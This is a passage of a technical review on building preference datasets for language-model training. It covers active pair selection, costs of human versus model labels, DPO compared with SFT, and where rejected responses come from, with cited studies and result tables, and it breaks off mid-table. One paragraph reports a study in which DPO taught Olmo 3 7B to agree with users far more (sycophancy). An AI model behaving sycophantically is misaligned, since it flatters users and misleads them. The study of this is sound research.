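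Active selection did make some runs more stable. When Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points on average, with very large differences between runs. With active selection, its accuracy hardly changed. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models, and the stability did not lead to higher win rates.

The extra computing time also matters less when people supply the labels. At $0.40 a comparison, a rule that makes 20% of 50,000 labels unnecessary saves $4,000, enough for 2,000 GPU-hours of selection at the $2 an hour assumed earlier.

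### Tests with people

Tests of active selection with real annotators are rare. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes one, though for simulated control tasks such as moving through a maze. With computer-generated labels, which always favoured the trajectory with the higher total reward, the study's active method matched or beat the alternatives on most tasks. When crowd workers provided the labels, none of the methods did better with active selection than with random, and none predicted the workers' preferences well.

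The result may not carry over to language models, but it is consistent with the concern about close pairs. Crowd workers disagree, and the method assumes a single consistent annotator. If several people each label different pairs, a rule meant to select surprising labels can end up selecting disagreements between people.

Better selection rules may reduce the number of labels needed. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that many existing rules come from general theories of experimental design that do not suit preference data. Their own rules needed fewer labels than earlier active learning methods on existing preference datasets. But because these tests used existing labels, they do not show how annotators would cope with a workload of mostly difficult pairs.

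### Dividing the labels between people and models

Yang and colleagues leave out the pairs that they do not send to the annotator. In *CoAct*, by contrast, a model labels some of them. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CoAct*, apply this to reasoning problems, where a model's agreement with itself helps to show which labels to trust:

1. The model answers each problem eight times. If five of the answers end in 42, that answer has a consistency of 5/8.
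2. A response with the most common final answer becomes the chosen response, and one with the least common becomes the rejected one.
3. If the consistency is below a threshold, the problem is a candidate for checking by an outside annotator, starting with the least consistent.
4. The annotator also checks some problems above the threshold, because a model can make the same mistake every time. The rule picks problems whose internal representations are least like those of problems already confirmed as correct.
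5. The model's own labels stand for the other problems above the threshold. Training leaves out the unchecked problems below it.

Late in the training of Llama 3 8B, 83 to 87% of the pairs that the fourth step selected had the wrong label. Selecting the least consistent pairs above the threshold instead gave 70 to 74%.

The next table gives Llama 3 8B's accuracy after four rounds of 300 outside labels each. WebInstruct here consists of physics problems. The uncertainty rule combines uncertainty about the preference with uncertainty about the response.

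| Method | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Random pairs | 34.6 | 12.1 | 9.6 |
| Uncertainty rule | 39.4 | 13.1 | 14.9 |
| CoAct, outside labels only | 36.4 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| CoAct, with the model's own labels | 41.2 | 12.1 | 15.2 |
| CoAct, with new problems as well | 43.6 | 14.5 | 16.0 |

The uncertainty rule beat random selection on all three benchmarks, and on two of the three with Qwen3 4B. This is stronger evidence for active selection than Oh and colleagues found, perhaps because the problems have definite answers and the budget was very small. CoAct's own selection did worse than the uncertainty rule when it used only outside labels. CoAct's lead comes from the model-labelled pairs and from new problems that the model wrote in the style of ones it could solve.

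The annotator was again a model, GPT-5 with access to the correct answers. GPT-5 did about as well without them, and Xu, Parmar and colleagues take this as a sign that strong models can replace people. The comparison included no people, so it shows only that GPT-5 can usually judge these problems without an answer key.

They also give a formula for the value of adding model labels. Suppose there are N_h correct human labels and N_m model labels, each of which is wrong with probability ε. Call the distance between a trained model's performance and the best possible performance its shortfall. Then:

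shortfall with human labels only / shortfall with both ≥ √(1 + N_m(1 − 2ε)² / N_h)

One model label therefore counts for (1 − 2ε)² of a correct label. At an error rate of 10% it counts for 0.64, at 25% for 0.25 and at 40% for 0.04. If a human label is always correct and costs eight times as much as a model label, human labels are better value only for pairs on which the model is wrong more than about 32% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are random. If the model always favours longer answers, collecting more of its labels will not average out that bias.

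A reward model can also pass the pairs it is uncertain about to a stronger model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* because strong judge models handle unfamiliar inputs better but cost much more to run. A builder could then send human annotators only the pairs on which the judge is also uncertain.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 used human labels

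The largest of these projects with real annotators trained reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million of them. People worked only in the first of two stages:

1. Language models describe each pair, including its type of task, whether it has an objective answer, how controversial it is and what a good response should do.
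2. People label a small "gold" set, using these descriptions, search engines and language models as aids. They make the final decision themselves.
3. The team trains a reward model on model-labelled pairs and tests it on the gold set.
4. For each gold pair, the team looks for similar pairs in the unverified pool. It retrieves up to eight if the reward model got the gold pair wrong, four if it was right with 60% confidence and one if it was right with 90% confidence.
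5. Several strong language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples.

Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The process differs from ordinary active learning because the human labels show where the reward model is weak, and language models then do most of the extra labelling there.

The second stage used no new human labels. If the preference of the best reward model from the first stage matched a pair's existing label, the team did not relabel the pair. Otherwise, the language models relabeled it. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check. In a sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and 92% of those they reversed. With an earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork model as the filter, the figures were 72% and 61%. Pan and colleagues used a model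 from the same series to define quality, which is another reason to be cautious about their scores.

To find out how much the human labels contributed, Liu, Zeng and colleagues repeated the first stage without them. The table shows average scores on reward-model benchmarks.

| Treatment of the pairs | Seed data | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by models only | 71.0 | 74.2 |
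| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Human guidance, with wrong labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance added 4.8 points to the score from the filtered data. When the team added another 12 million uncurated pairs, the reward model was no better than the one trained on the seed data. The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. It also agreed with people on 81.2% of a separate set of pairs, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

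These results support using a small number of human labels to guide a large number of model labels. They don't show that people should label the most uncertain pairs, because annotators started with objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they could not decide. The team found that many public pairs give a very ambiguous signal about which response is better. In early experiments, mixing contradictory preferences also led reward models to rely on spurious features such as formatting.

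### What the human labels cost

Liu, Zeng and colleagues estimate that each human-labelled pair costs $0.10 to $0.70 and takes 10 seconds to 5 minutes. They say fewer than 500,000 pairs were fully verified. The number may be much lower, because 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for nine months comes to about 80,000 to 120,000. At $0.40 each, 100,000 labels would cost $40,000 and 500,000 would cost $200,000. Some of the paper's authors also labelled pairs without pay, so a team that paid all its annotators would probably spend more.

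The next table uses the project's agreement figures to compare the value of different labels. It divides each label's price by (1 − 2ε)², taking disagreement with the gold labels as the error rate ε. The prices are $0.05 for a model label, from an example in the paper, and $0.40 for a human one.

| Labeller | Agreement, objective pairs | Agreement, subjective pairs | Cost per correct-label equivalent, objective | Cost per correct-label equivalent, subjective |
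|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% | $0.20 | $0.74 |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% | $1.04 | $1.48 |
| Human-guided models with retrieved examples | 93% | 84% | $0.07 | $0.11 |
| People following the full procedure | 100% by definition | 100% by definition | $0.40 | $0.40 |

Careful human labels are better value than unguided models' labels on subjective pairs and worse value on objective ones. This supports sending people the pairs on which models are unreliable, provided people can agree on an answer. Once a good gold set exists, guided models are the cheapest source of both kinds of label. Their advantage is probably smaller than it looks, because their examples came from the same gold set used to test them and their mistakes are unlikely to be random.

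### Reward models and DPO need different pairs

Close pairs should be more useful for training a reward model than for DPO. During RLHF, a reward model has to rank several responses from the same language model, and many of them will be similar in quality. Because the reward model doesn't write responses itself, it can learn from a comparison between two mediocre proofs which kind of mistake is worse, and use that to rank better proofs later.

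DPO trains the language model on the responses themselves. If a pair consists of two mediocre proofs, the chosen one gives the model little worth imitating, and the small difference in quality gives it little information about how to improve. *Finding the Sweet Spot* showed in tests that pairs of excellent responses can be just as unhelpful.

The next table lists what each study trained.

| Study | Trained model | Annotator | Active selection compared with random |
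|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Language model, with DPO | Reward model | Better with small margins, worse with large ones |
| Oh and colleagues | Language model, with online DPO | Reward models and GPT-5 | No consistent difference |
| Xu, Parmar and colleagues | Language model, with DPO plus an SFT term | GPT-5 | Usually better |
| *Subspace Inference* | Reward model for control tasks | Computer-generated labels | On par or better on most tasks |
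| *Subspace Inference* | Reward model for control tasks | Crowd workers | No better |
| Liu, Zeng and colleagues | Reward model | People and language models | Not compared for human labels |

The studies do not consistently show selection succeeding for reward models and failing for DPO, and none trains both kinds of model on the same selected pairs. The closest comparison is by Qi and colleagues, who filtered pairs that already had labels. On the Skywork dataset, the pairs with the smallest implicit gaps beat random pairs by 4.0 points for training a reward model and by 1.0 point for DPO. The larger gain for the reward model is as expected, but the two scores come from different benchmarks.

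Yang and colleagues' success with DPO is not necessarily a counterexample, because their model was a poor judge of its own pairs, and those with a small predicted margin often differed substantially in quality. As the model's predictions improve, a small margin becomes better evidence that the responses are close in quality, and DPO should gain less from such pairs. A builder using DPO could instead ask people to judge pairs on which two scorers disagree but at least one predicts a large gap. If people confirm the gap, the pair is useful for training.

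### Buying preferences or true answers

Annotators can also supply the right answer instead of choosing between two responses. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, model how to divide a budget between the two. A preference costs 1 unit, and a true answer together with the preference it implies costs ρ units. With a budget of B units, the builder can afford any combination that satisfies:

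ρ × (number of true answers) + (number of preferences) ≤ B

The theory always requires some true answers. Suppose two models rate the politeness of a request at 3 and 5, while the true rating is 1. An annotator will say that 3 is closer, which shows that the true rating is below 4, but would say the same if it were 3. If both models are biased upwards, comparing their ratings cannot show by how much, however many comparisons the builder buys. Whether preferences are worth buying in addition to true answers depends on how much information they add for their price.

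The method starts with a small set of items that have true answers. It uses them to estimate which kinds of items benefit most from a true answer, a preference or no human label, then assigns each new item a probability for each of the three options.

Dong and colleagues apply this to statistical estimates, such as the relationship between hedging and politeness in online requests. They do not train a language model, so a builder cannot use the method to decide how to divide a DPO budget. The analogy works best for prompts with one correct answer, because that answer also shows which of two responses is right, whereas an expert's essay does not show which of two other essays is better. The underlying problem still applies, though, because people who only compare a model's responses cannot supply a good answer that the model never wrote.

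### Spending $20,000

At $0.40 per comparison, the middle of the Skywork range, 50,000 comparisons cost $20,000. The price of an expert-written response depends heavily on the subject. If we assume an expert earns $50 an hour and needs half an hour per response, each response costs $25, as much as 62.5 comparisons.

| Spent on written responses | Written responses | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 50,000 |
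| $5,000 | 200 | 37,500 |
| $10,000 | 400 | 25,000 |
| $20,000 | 800 | 0 |

At $5 a response, the whole budget would buy 4,000, and at $100 it would buy 200.

Comparisons are the natural data to buy for a reward model, and few of them need to come from humans. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest dividing a budget between human labels, human-guided model labels at about $0.05 each and automatic checks of existing labels at about $0.01 each. With $20,000, a builder could buy 25,000 human comparisons for $10,000, 100,000 guided labels for $5,000 and 500,000 automatic checks for $5,000. The builder could follow Yang and colleagues and put more than half of the human comparisons into the first round. Half of that round should be random pairs and the other half pairs chosen by the selection rule, so that the builder can train one reward model on each half and see whether the rule helps before spending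 the rest.

For DPO, a judge model could score responses to 50,000 prompts for about $2,000, at the Tülu 3 rate of just under 4 cents a prompt. Another $2,000 would pay people to check the 5,000 pairs with the most doubtful labels. The remaining $16,000 would buy 640 expert responses, enough for about 1.3% of the prompts. If those prompts were chosen at random, the expert responses would mostly replace answers that were already adequate. They would do more good on prompts where every generated response scores badly, because comparing those responses can't produce a good one.

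## Does preference training do more than imitate the chosen response?

If DPO mostly teaches a model to imitate the chosen responses, their quality limits how good the model can get, and a builder should pay for better ones. If the model learns from the difference between the two responses, it can end up better than both, and mediocre chosen responses may be good enough. The most direct test is to train one copy of a model on the full pairs with DPO and another on the chosen responses alone with SFT. Pan and colleagues got nearly equal results from the two, but in experiments by Geng and colleagues, SFT made the model worse and DPO improved it. The source of the rejected responses explains much of this conflict.

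### When DPO reduces to SFT

Pan and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.5) that one form of online DPO is almost the same as SFT. The chosen responses stay fixed throughout training. Each rejected response is a fresh sample from the model as it stands at that moment, and nobody checks that it is the worse of the two. The proof starts from the DPO gradient and the weight it gives each pair:

1. The weight is σ(z), where z is the rejected response's implicit reward minus the chosen one's. If z is small, σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4, so every pair has a weight of roughly one half.
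2. With equal weights, the pushes away from the rejected responses cancel on average. The model's probabilities have to add up to 1, so it cannot make all of its own answers less likely at once.
3. The pushes towards the chosen responses do not cancel, and they are the same pushes that SFT would give.
4. The z/4 part of the weight leaves a smaller term, which acts as a penalty for drifting away from the reference model.

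The result is:

DPO gradient ≈ (β/2) · ∇[ SFT loss + (β/2) · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the first section. At a β of 0.1, the penalty has a weight of only 0.05. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the model can get in this setting, and that a shrinking gap between those responses and the model's own samples does little harm. The gap shrinks as the model improves, but the model was not learning much from its own samples anyway.

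The approximation is accurate only when z is small, and z can be large even when β is small because it also depends on how far the log probabilities of whole responses have moved. Suppose β is 0.1 and the chosen response's log ratio is 10 higher than the rejected one's. Then z is −1, the true weight is 0.27 and the approximation gives 0.25. If the difference grows to 30, the true weight is 0.05, but the approximation gives −0.25, which would push the model the wrong way. The theorem therefore describes early training better than late training. It also drops a term that reduces the weight of chosen responses the model has already learned, although that term is of the same order as the penalty it keeps.

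Most preference datasets do not meet the theorem's conditions, because their rejected responses are fixed in advance and often come from other models.

### What the rejected response adds

The toy model with three possible responses, A (good), B (mediocre) and C (poor), shows what happens when the rejected responses come from elsewhere. At the first step of DPO, each response's score changes in proportion to its share of the chosen responses minus its share of the rejected ones. This difference splits into two parts:

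chosen share − rejected share = (chosen share − model's share) + (model's share − rejected share)

The first bracket is the SFT step. The second is the push away from the rejected responses, which is zero when those responses come from the model itself, as in Theorem 4.5. In the next table, the chosen and rejected responses are both worse than what the model already writes. The average grade counts A as 2, B as 1 and C as 0, and the step size is set so that the scores change by exactly these differences.

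| | A | B | C | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Chosen responses | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Rejected responses | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Model after one SFT step | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Model after one DPO step | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.96 |

SFT lowers the model's quality towards that of the chosen responses. DPO improves the model because the rejected responses contain even fewer good answers and even more poor ones.

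When pairs are on-policy, meaning that the model writes two answers to each prompt and a judge marks the better one, the chosen and rejected answers together have the same distribution as the model's own output. The two brackets are then equal, so the first DPO step goes in the same direction as SFT on the chosen answers. This also holds for language models, by the same cancellation. DPO and SFT update the model in different directions when the responses come from other models or when the model has moved away from its starting point.

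### Continued SFT against DPO on the same responses

To test the theorem, Pan and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B SFT on the best response to each prompt from their five-tier experiment, using either continued SFT or online DPO. The table gives the results on UltraFeedback. Its last row comes from the five-tier experiment itself, where the chosen responses were the same and the rejected response was always the worst of the five.

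| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Continued SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| Online DPO, model's own samples rejected | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| Standard DPO, worst response rejected | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

Continued SFT and online DPO score close to each other on every benchmark, as the theorem predicts. On Open Assistant 2 they are even closer, with AlpacaEval 2 scores of 18.7 and 19.0. Online DPO scores slightly higher in nine of the ten comparisons, so it may add a little beyond imitation.

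The last row, by contrast, suggests that preference training can do more than imitate. Standard DPO matched the other two methods on AlpacaEval 2, but it beat continued SFT by 3.2 points on MMLU, 3.3 on IFEval and 5.1 on TruthfulQA. SFT on the best available responses slightly lowered MMLU and IFEval scores, so imitation alone cannot explain DPO's gains on those two benchmarks. The penalty for drifting from the reference model is unlikely to explain them either, because online DPO has that penalty too and did little better than SFT.

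On Open Assistant 2, standard DPO beat SFT by 2.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.4 on MMLU, but trailed it by 0.3 on GSM8K. Pan and colleagues present the match between SFT and online DPO as support for the central role of the chosen response. Their results also show that a model learns something from a fixed, clearly worse rejected response that it does not learn from imitation, and that this effect barely shows up in AlpacaEval 2 scores on UltraFeedback.

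### Responses that are worse than the model

The case against pure imitation is stronger when the chosen responses are worse than what the model can already write. Geng and colleagues built such a dataset by filtering UltraFeedback with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models' answers. They removed every response from a model rated above 1100, including those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The best remaining generator, Vicuna 33B, was rated 1091. The two models they trained, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, were rated 1103 and 1176. The averages in the table cover eight benchmarks.

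| Training | 3B average | 8B average | 8B AlpacaEval 2 | 8B IFEval | 8B MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 | 24.9 | 78.2 | 43.0 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 | 8.9 | 59.9 | 34.6 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 | 26.3 | 81.1 | 43.9 |

The 8B model lost 7.8 points from SFT and gained 0.6 from DPO. The size of the loss matters less than its direction, because the lowest learning rate Geng and colleagues tried for SFT was higher than the highest they tried for DPO, and a lower rate would have done less damage. But no learning rate would have made imitating these responses improve the model, whereas DPO improved it slightly.

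The experiment with bold headings shows the same difference more clearly. SFT on responses with three sections lowered the average number of sections from 5.9 to 4.4, and SFT on responses with two lowered it to 2.9, while DPO on pairs that preferred three sections to two raised it to 81.1. SFT can also exceed the number in its training responses, as when a model trained on responses with nine sections averaged 24.6.

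In a third experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the chosen responses for its own training and a smaller model wrote the rejected ones, so nearly all of the signal came from the rejected responses. This is nearly the reverse of Pan and colleagues' online DPO, where the model being trained wrote the rejected responses and the chosen ones provided nearly all of the signal. SFT on the model's own answers lowered its average from 63.9 to 62.7, while DPO raised it to 64.3.

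On AlpacaEval 2, the rejected side alone added 0.8 points, while the chosen side added 24.9 in Pan and colleagues' test. The comparison favors the chosen side, because it was tested on Tülu 3 8B SFT, which had not been through preference training, while the rejected side was tested on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had. Still, it suggests that good chosen responses help far more when the model has a lot to learn from them.

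### Better responses that the model cannot use

Imitation can also fail when the chosen responses are much better than the model's own. Ettinger and colleagues compared DPO with further SFT on the chosen responses for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. The chosen responses came from the far stronger Qwen3 32B. The model's average score was about 70 beforehand. SFT lowered it to about 65, while DPO, using responses from Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones, raised it to about 73.

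One possible reason is that the model had already learned most of what it could by imitation. Geng and colleagues offer a similar explanation for Tülu 3 8B SFT, which had been trained on human-written and GPT-4o responses before their experiments. Responses from a stronger model may therefore not help, even if they are better.

DPO on the same Olmo 3 pairs can also fail. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), a first attempt at DPO with these pairs left the model less accurate than its SFT checkpoint. Part of the problem was a mechanism that spreads work evenly among the experts. DPO changed the top expert for 54% of tokens with this mechanism on, but only 5% with it off. After the team adjusted the training, DPO made the responses more helpful without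 harming reasoning. A single disappointing run with SFT or DPO may therefore be due more to the settings than to the data.

Some of what a model learns from DPO beyond imitation is unwelcome. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* compared DPO with SFT on the instruct version of Olmo 3 7B. On one of the study's measures of sycophancy, the model scored 38.1 after DPO with Qwen3 32B responses preferred to Qwen3 0.6B responses, but 21.3 after SFT on the same chosen responses. With the labels swapped, DPO lowered the score to 0.6. The contrast between the two Qwen models' responses evidently teaches the model to agree with the user much more than the chosen responses alone do, so reading only the chosen responses would not be enough to find the problem.

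### Does the trained model pass its teachers?

If the chosen responses limit how well a trained model can perform, it should not outscore the model that wrote them. Geng and colleagues report scores for both models, so we can check this. Each cell in the next table gives the score of the model that wrote the chosen responses, then the score of Tülu 3 8B SFT after DPO.

| Pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MATH |
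|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 7.2 → 15.8 | 66.2 → 79.8 | 41.6 → 39.9 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 18.7 → 24.9 | 75.7 → 81.5 | 39.6 → 40.9 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 17.8 → 36.1 | 77.7 → 83.4 | 63.1 → 42.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT before training | 12.2 | 76.0 | 31.2 |

The trained model beat its teacher in seven of the nine cases. After training on the Qwen 3B pairs, its AlpacaEval 2 score was about twice Qwen 3B's. This result and the two GSM8K results with weaker teachers are equally hard to explain by imitation. Both exceptions are on MATH, where the Qwen teachers started well ahead of the student, so the gains may be ordinary imitation.

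These scores do not fit a strict ceiling, but they do not completely settle the matter. A small model may write better answers to the training prompts than its benchmark scores suggest, and Tülu 3 8B SFT may already have had abilities that almost any preference training would bring out.

### Reconciling the two studies

Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen responses kept helping, while Geng and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off once the model generating them was about as strong as the model being trained. Both started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, so the disagreement cannot come from the starting model, but almost everything else differed between the two studies.

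| | Pan and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of chosen quality | Reward-model score of each response | Benchmark average of the generator |
| Way of improving it | Pick a better response from a mixed pool | Use a larger generator |
| Source of rejected responses | The same pool, or the current model in online DPO | A smaller model from the same family |
| Benchmark with the main result | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 11 benchmarks |
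| DPO settings | β of 0.1, two epochs | β of 5 or 10 with log ratios divided by length, one epoch |

The settings differ less than the values of β suggest. Dividing a β of 5 by 709 tokens, the average length of Qwen 3B's chosen responses, gives about 0.007, which is still less than a tenth of Pan and colleagues' value. At this lower value, a pair keeps its influence until the model has moved much further from the reference model, which leaves more room to go past the chosen response.

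The results could be consistent if the quality of the chosen response matters a lot up to the model's present level and less beyond it. This is an inference, because neither study set out to test it, but the levelling-off that Geng and colleagues found with DPO supports it directly. SFT on the same responses, by contrast, improved the model only when the generator was stronger than the model, and the gains kept growing with the generator's strength. DPO on the 3B model's responses raised the average more than SFT on the 72B model's responses.

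The idea is harder to check against Pan and colleagues' data, because they do not report separate scores for the starting model's own responses. SFT results are a rough substitute, since imitation should help only where the responses are better than the model's own. By that measure, the best UltraFeedback responses were much better than the model's on AlpacaEval 2, where SFT raised the score from 12.7 to 35.8, but no better on MMLU and IFEval. A dataset can therefore be above a model's level for one purpose and not for another.

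The inference does not hold up well on AlpacaEval 2. If chosen quality mattered less above the model's level, the gains in the five-tier experiment should have faded towards the top. Per point of reward, the score rose by 1.3 from the low to the medium tier, 4.4 from medium to high and 2.4 from high to best, so the gains shrank at the last step but did not stop. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, however, Qwen 3B's responses led to a higher AlpacaEval 2 score than the much better ones in the Tülu 3 data.

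The two ways of improving the chosen responses may explain this. Picking the best of five with a reward model selects for the qualities that model scores highly, and the AlpacaEval 2 judge may score much the same qualities highly. A larger generator improves responses more generally, but not necessarily in ways that raise the judge's scores.

Dataset builders can reasonably use the inference as a guide to average benchmark scores, but the evidence for it is weak when the goal is to please a judge or a user in conversation. The inference also does not imply that chosen responses far above the model's level are safe to pair with any rejected response, as Geng and colleagues' two harmful pairings with the 72B model showed.

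### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Some 2026 studies come close to a decisive test, but they change the quality of the chosen responses and the gap between chosen and rejected responses at the same time, so they cannot separate the two effects. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee and colleagues used increasingly strong generators for the chosen responses and kept the rejected generator the same. Curci and colleagues made a similar comparison, with Qwen3 0.6B writing the rejected responses and either Qwen3 4B or Qwen3 32B writing the chosen ones. Over five sets of runs, the average change in benchmark scores was between −1.0% and 1.6% with the 4B model and between −0.1% and 0.7% with the 32B model, so a much stronger chosen generator and a wider gap brought no reliable gain.

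A cleaner experiment would vary the two independently for one starting model, such as Tülu 3 8B SFT:

1. Score the model's own responses to the training prompts, with both a reward model and a judge model, to establish its present level.
2. Collect responses to the same prompts from generators of many strengths, and score them the same way.
3. Build datasets in which the chosen responses average one standard deviation below the model's level, equal to it, one above and two above. For each, make three versions in which the rejected responses are 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations worse than the chosen ones. Keep the lengths similar throughout.
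4. Run DPO on all 12 datasets and SFT on the four sets of chosen responses.
5. Repeat DPO with the model's own current samples as the rejected responses, to see whether the results move towards those of SFT.
6. Test every model on AlpacaEval 2 and on the 11 benchmarks that Geng and colleagues used.

If DPO mostly imitates the chosen response, its results should follow those of SFT, and the three gap sizes should give similar scores. If it learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, pairs in which both are worse than the model's own responses should still help, and a wider gap should help more, up to a point. If the proposed reconciliation is right, scores should rise quickly as the chosen responses improve to the model's level, and slowly after that. The pattern might differ between AlpacaEval 2 and the other benchmarks.

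The experiment is affordable. On one node of H100 GPUs, Geng and colleagues needed four to six hours for DPO with 100,000 pairs and two to four hours for SFT with 100,000 examples. With eight GPUs per node and three random seeds, training on the 12 DPO datasets and four SFT datasets would take about 1,730 GPU-hours, or about $3,500 at $2 per GPU-hour. Generating and scoring the responses, running online DPO and tuning the learning rates would add to the cost.

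Before paying for better chosen responses, a builder can train the model on a sample of the current data, using SFT on the chosen responses and, separately, DPO on the pairs, with several learning rates for each. At 100,000 examples, one SFT run costs $32 to $64 and one DPO run $64 to $96. If SFT does as well as DPO on the benchmarks that matter, the rejected responses are adding little, and the builder should spend the money on improving the chosen ones. If SFT lowers the scores and DPO raises them, the model is learning mainly from the difference between chosen and rejected responses, and the builder should examine the rejected ones before buying better chosen ones.

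## Which models should write the responses, and how many?

After deciding how good the two responses in a pair should be, a builder still has to choose which models will write them. The model being trained is an obvious candidate, because its responses contain the mistakes it makes. Other models may be cheaper or better, but their responses have their own patterns, which the trained model can pick up through DPO.

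### Responses from the model being trained

Pan and colleagues mixed on-policy responses into two UltraFeedback datasets, one with good chosen responses and one with poor ones.

| Chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 76.9 |
| Good | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 | 76.7 |
| Good | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 | 76.2 |
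| Poor | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 | 76.5 |
| Poor | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 | 76.3 |
| Poor | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 | 76.5 |

A 10% share of on-policy data added 4.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the chosen responses were good, but only 1.9 when they were poor. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data cannot make up for poor chosen responses. A 20% share was no better than 10%, and with good chosen responses, both shares lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 2 points. Judging by their scores, the two starting datasets come from the best-over-low and low-over-worst runs of the five-tier experiment. If so, their rejected responses also differ, and the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the chosen ones.

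Pan and colleagues describe the on-policy responses as rejected ones, and the chosen responses have the same average score whatever the share of on-policy responses. If only the rejected responses changed, replacing a tenth of them with on-policy ones raised AlpacaEval 2 by 4.9 points. Lowering all the rejected responses from the high tier to the worst added only 2.9 points. The source of a rejected response may therefore matter more than its score.

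More on-policy data is not necessarily better. Online DPO, in which the model writes every rejected response, scored 37.6 with the best chosen responses. Pan and colleagues stopped at 20% because earlier work had found that too much on-policy data can make training unstable. A 10% share also requires on-policy responses for only about 4,200 of their 41,633 prompts.

### Wrong answers from smaller models

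A common recipe for training a student model on a stronger teacher's answers uses the teacher's response as the chosen one and the student's own response as the rejected one. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, tested whether the student is really the best source of rejected responses. Their students were four Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the main experiment was on programming:

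1. The student goes through SFT on GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 problems. All of the solutions pass their unit tests.
2. For another 24,248 problems, GPT-4o writes the chosen responses, which also pass.
3. A frozen model writes the rejected responses, each of which fails at least one test.
4. DPO trains the student on the pairs. For each student, only the rejected responses differ between runs.

The table shows the average success rate on 5,000 new problems, with four answers sampled per problem. The student's "original" answers come from the model before SFT on GPT-4o's solutions.

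| Student | Before DPO | More SFT on chosen responses | Rejected: own answers after SFT | Rejected: own original answers | Rejected: smaller models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 57.4 to 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 61.6 to 62.6 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 64.7 to 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 66.7 to 67.5 |

Smaller Qwen models were the better source of rejected responses in all 18 combinations of student and smaller model. For the 7B student, changing only the rejected responses raised the score from 52.7 to 58.5, which limits the claim that rejected responses hardly matter. However, the choice among the smaller models changed the score by at most about one point. Pan and colleagues varied the rejected response within a pool of answers mostly from other models, so both studies may be right about the range they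 tested.

DPO made the 7B and 14B students worse when the rejected responses were their own wrong answers. Pan and colleagues' Theorem 4.5, which likens online DPO to SFT, does not apply here because it assumes fresh, unfiltered samples, and these rejected responses were a fixed set of wrong answers.

The advantage of smaller models is narrower on other measures. The 14B student solved 73.7% of problems at least once in four attempts after training to reject its own post-SFT answers, and between 73.1% and 74.0% after training to reject smaller models' answers. The smaller models' mistakes therefore made the student more consistent but hardly increased the number of problems it could solve. On a weighted average of four other coding benchmarks, rejecting smaller models' answers worked better than rejecting the student's original answers in 16 of 18 combinations. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics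 problems, rejecting answers from Qwen models worked better in 11 of 14, and the three exceptions, all with the 72B student, trailed by at most 0.3 points.

For the 14B student, Cai and colleagues also mixed rejected responses from the smaller model with the student's original answers. The next table gives the success rate as the smaller model's share of the rejected responses grows.

| Smaller model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
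|---|---|---|---|---|---|
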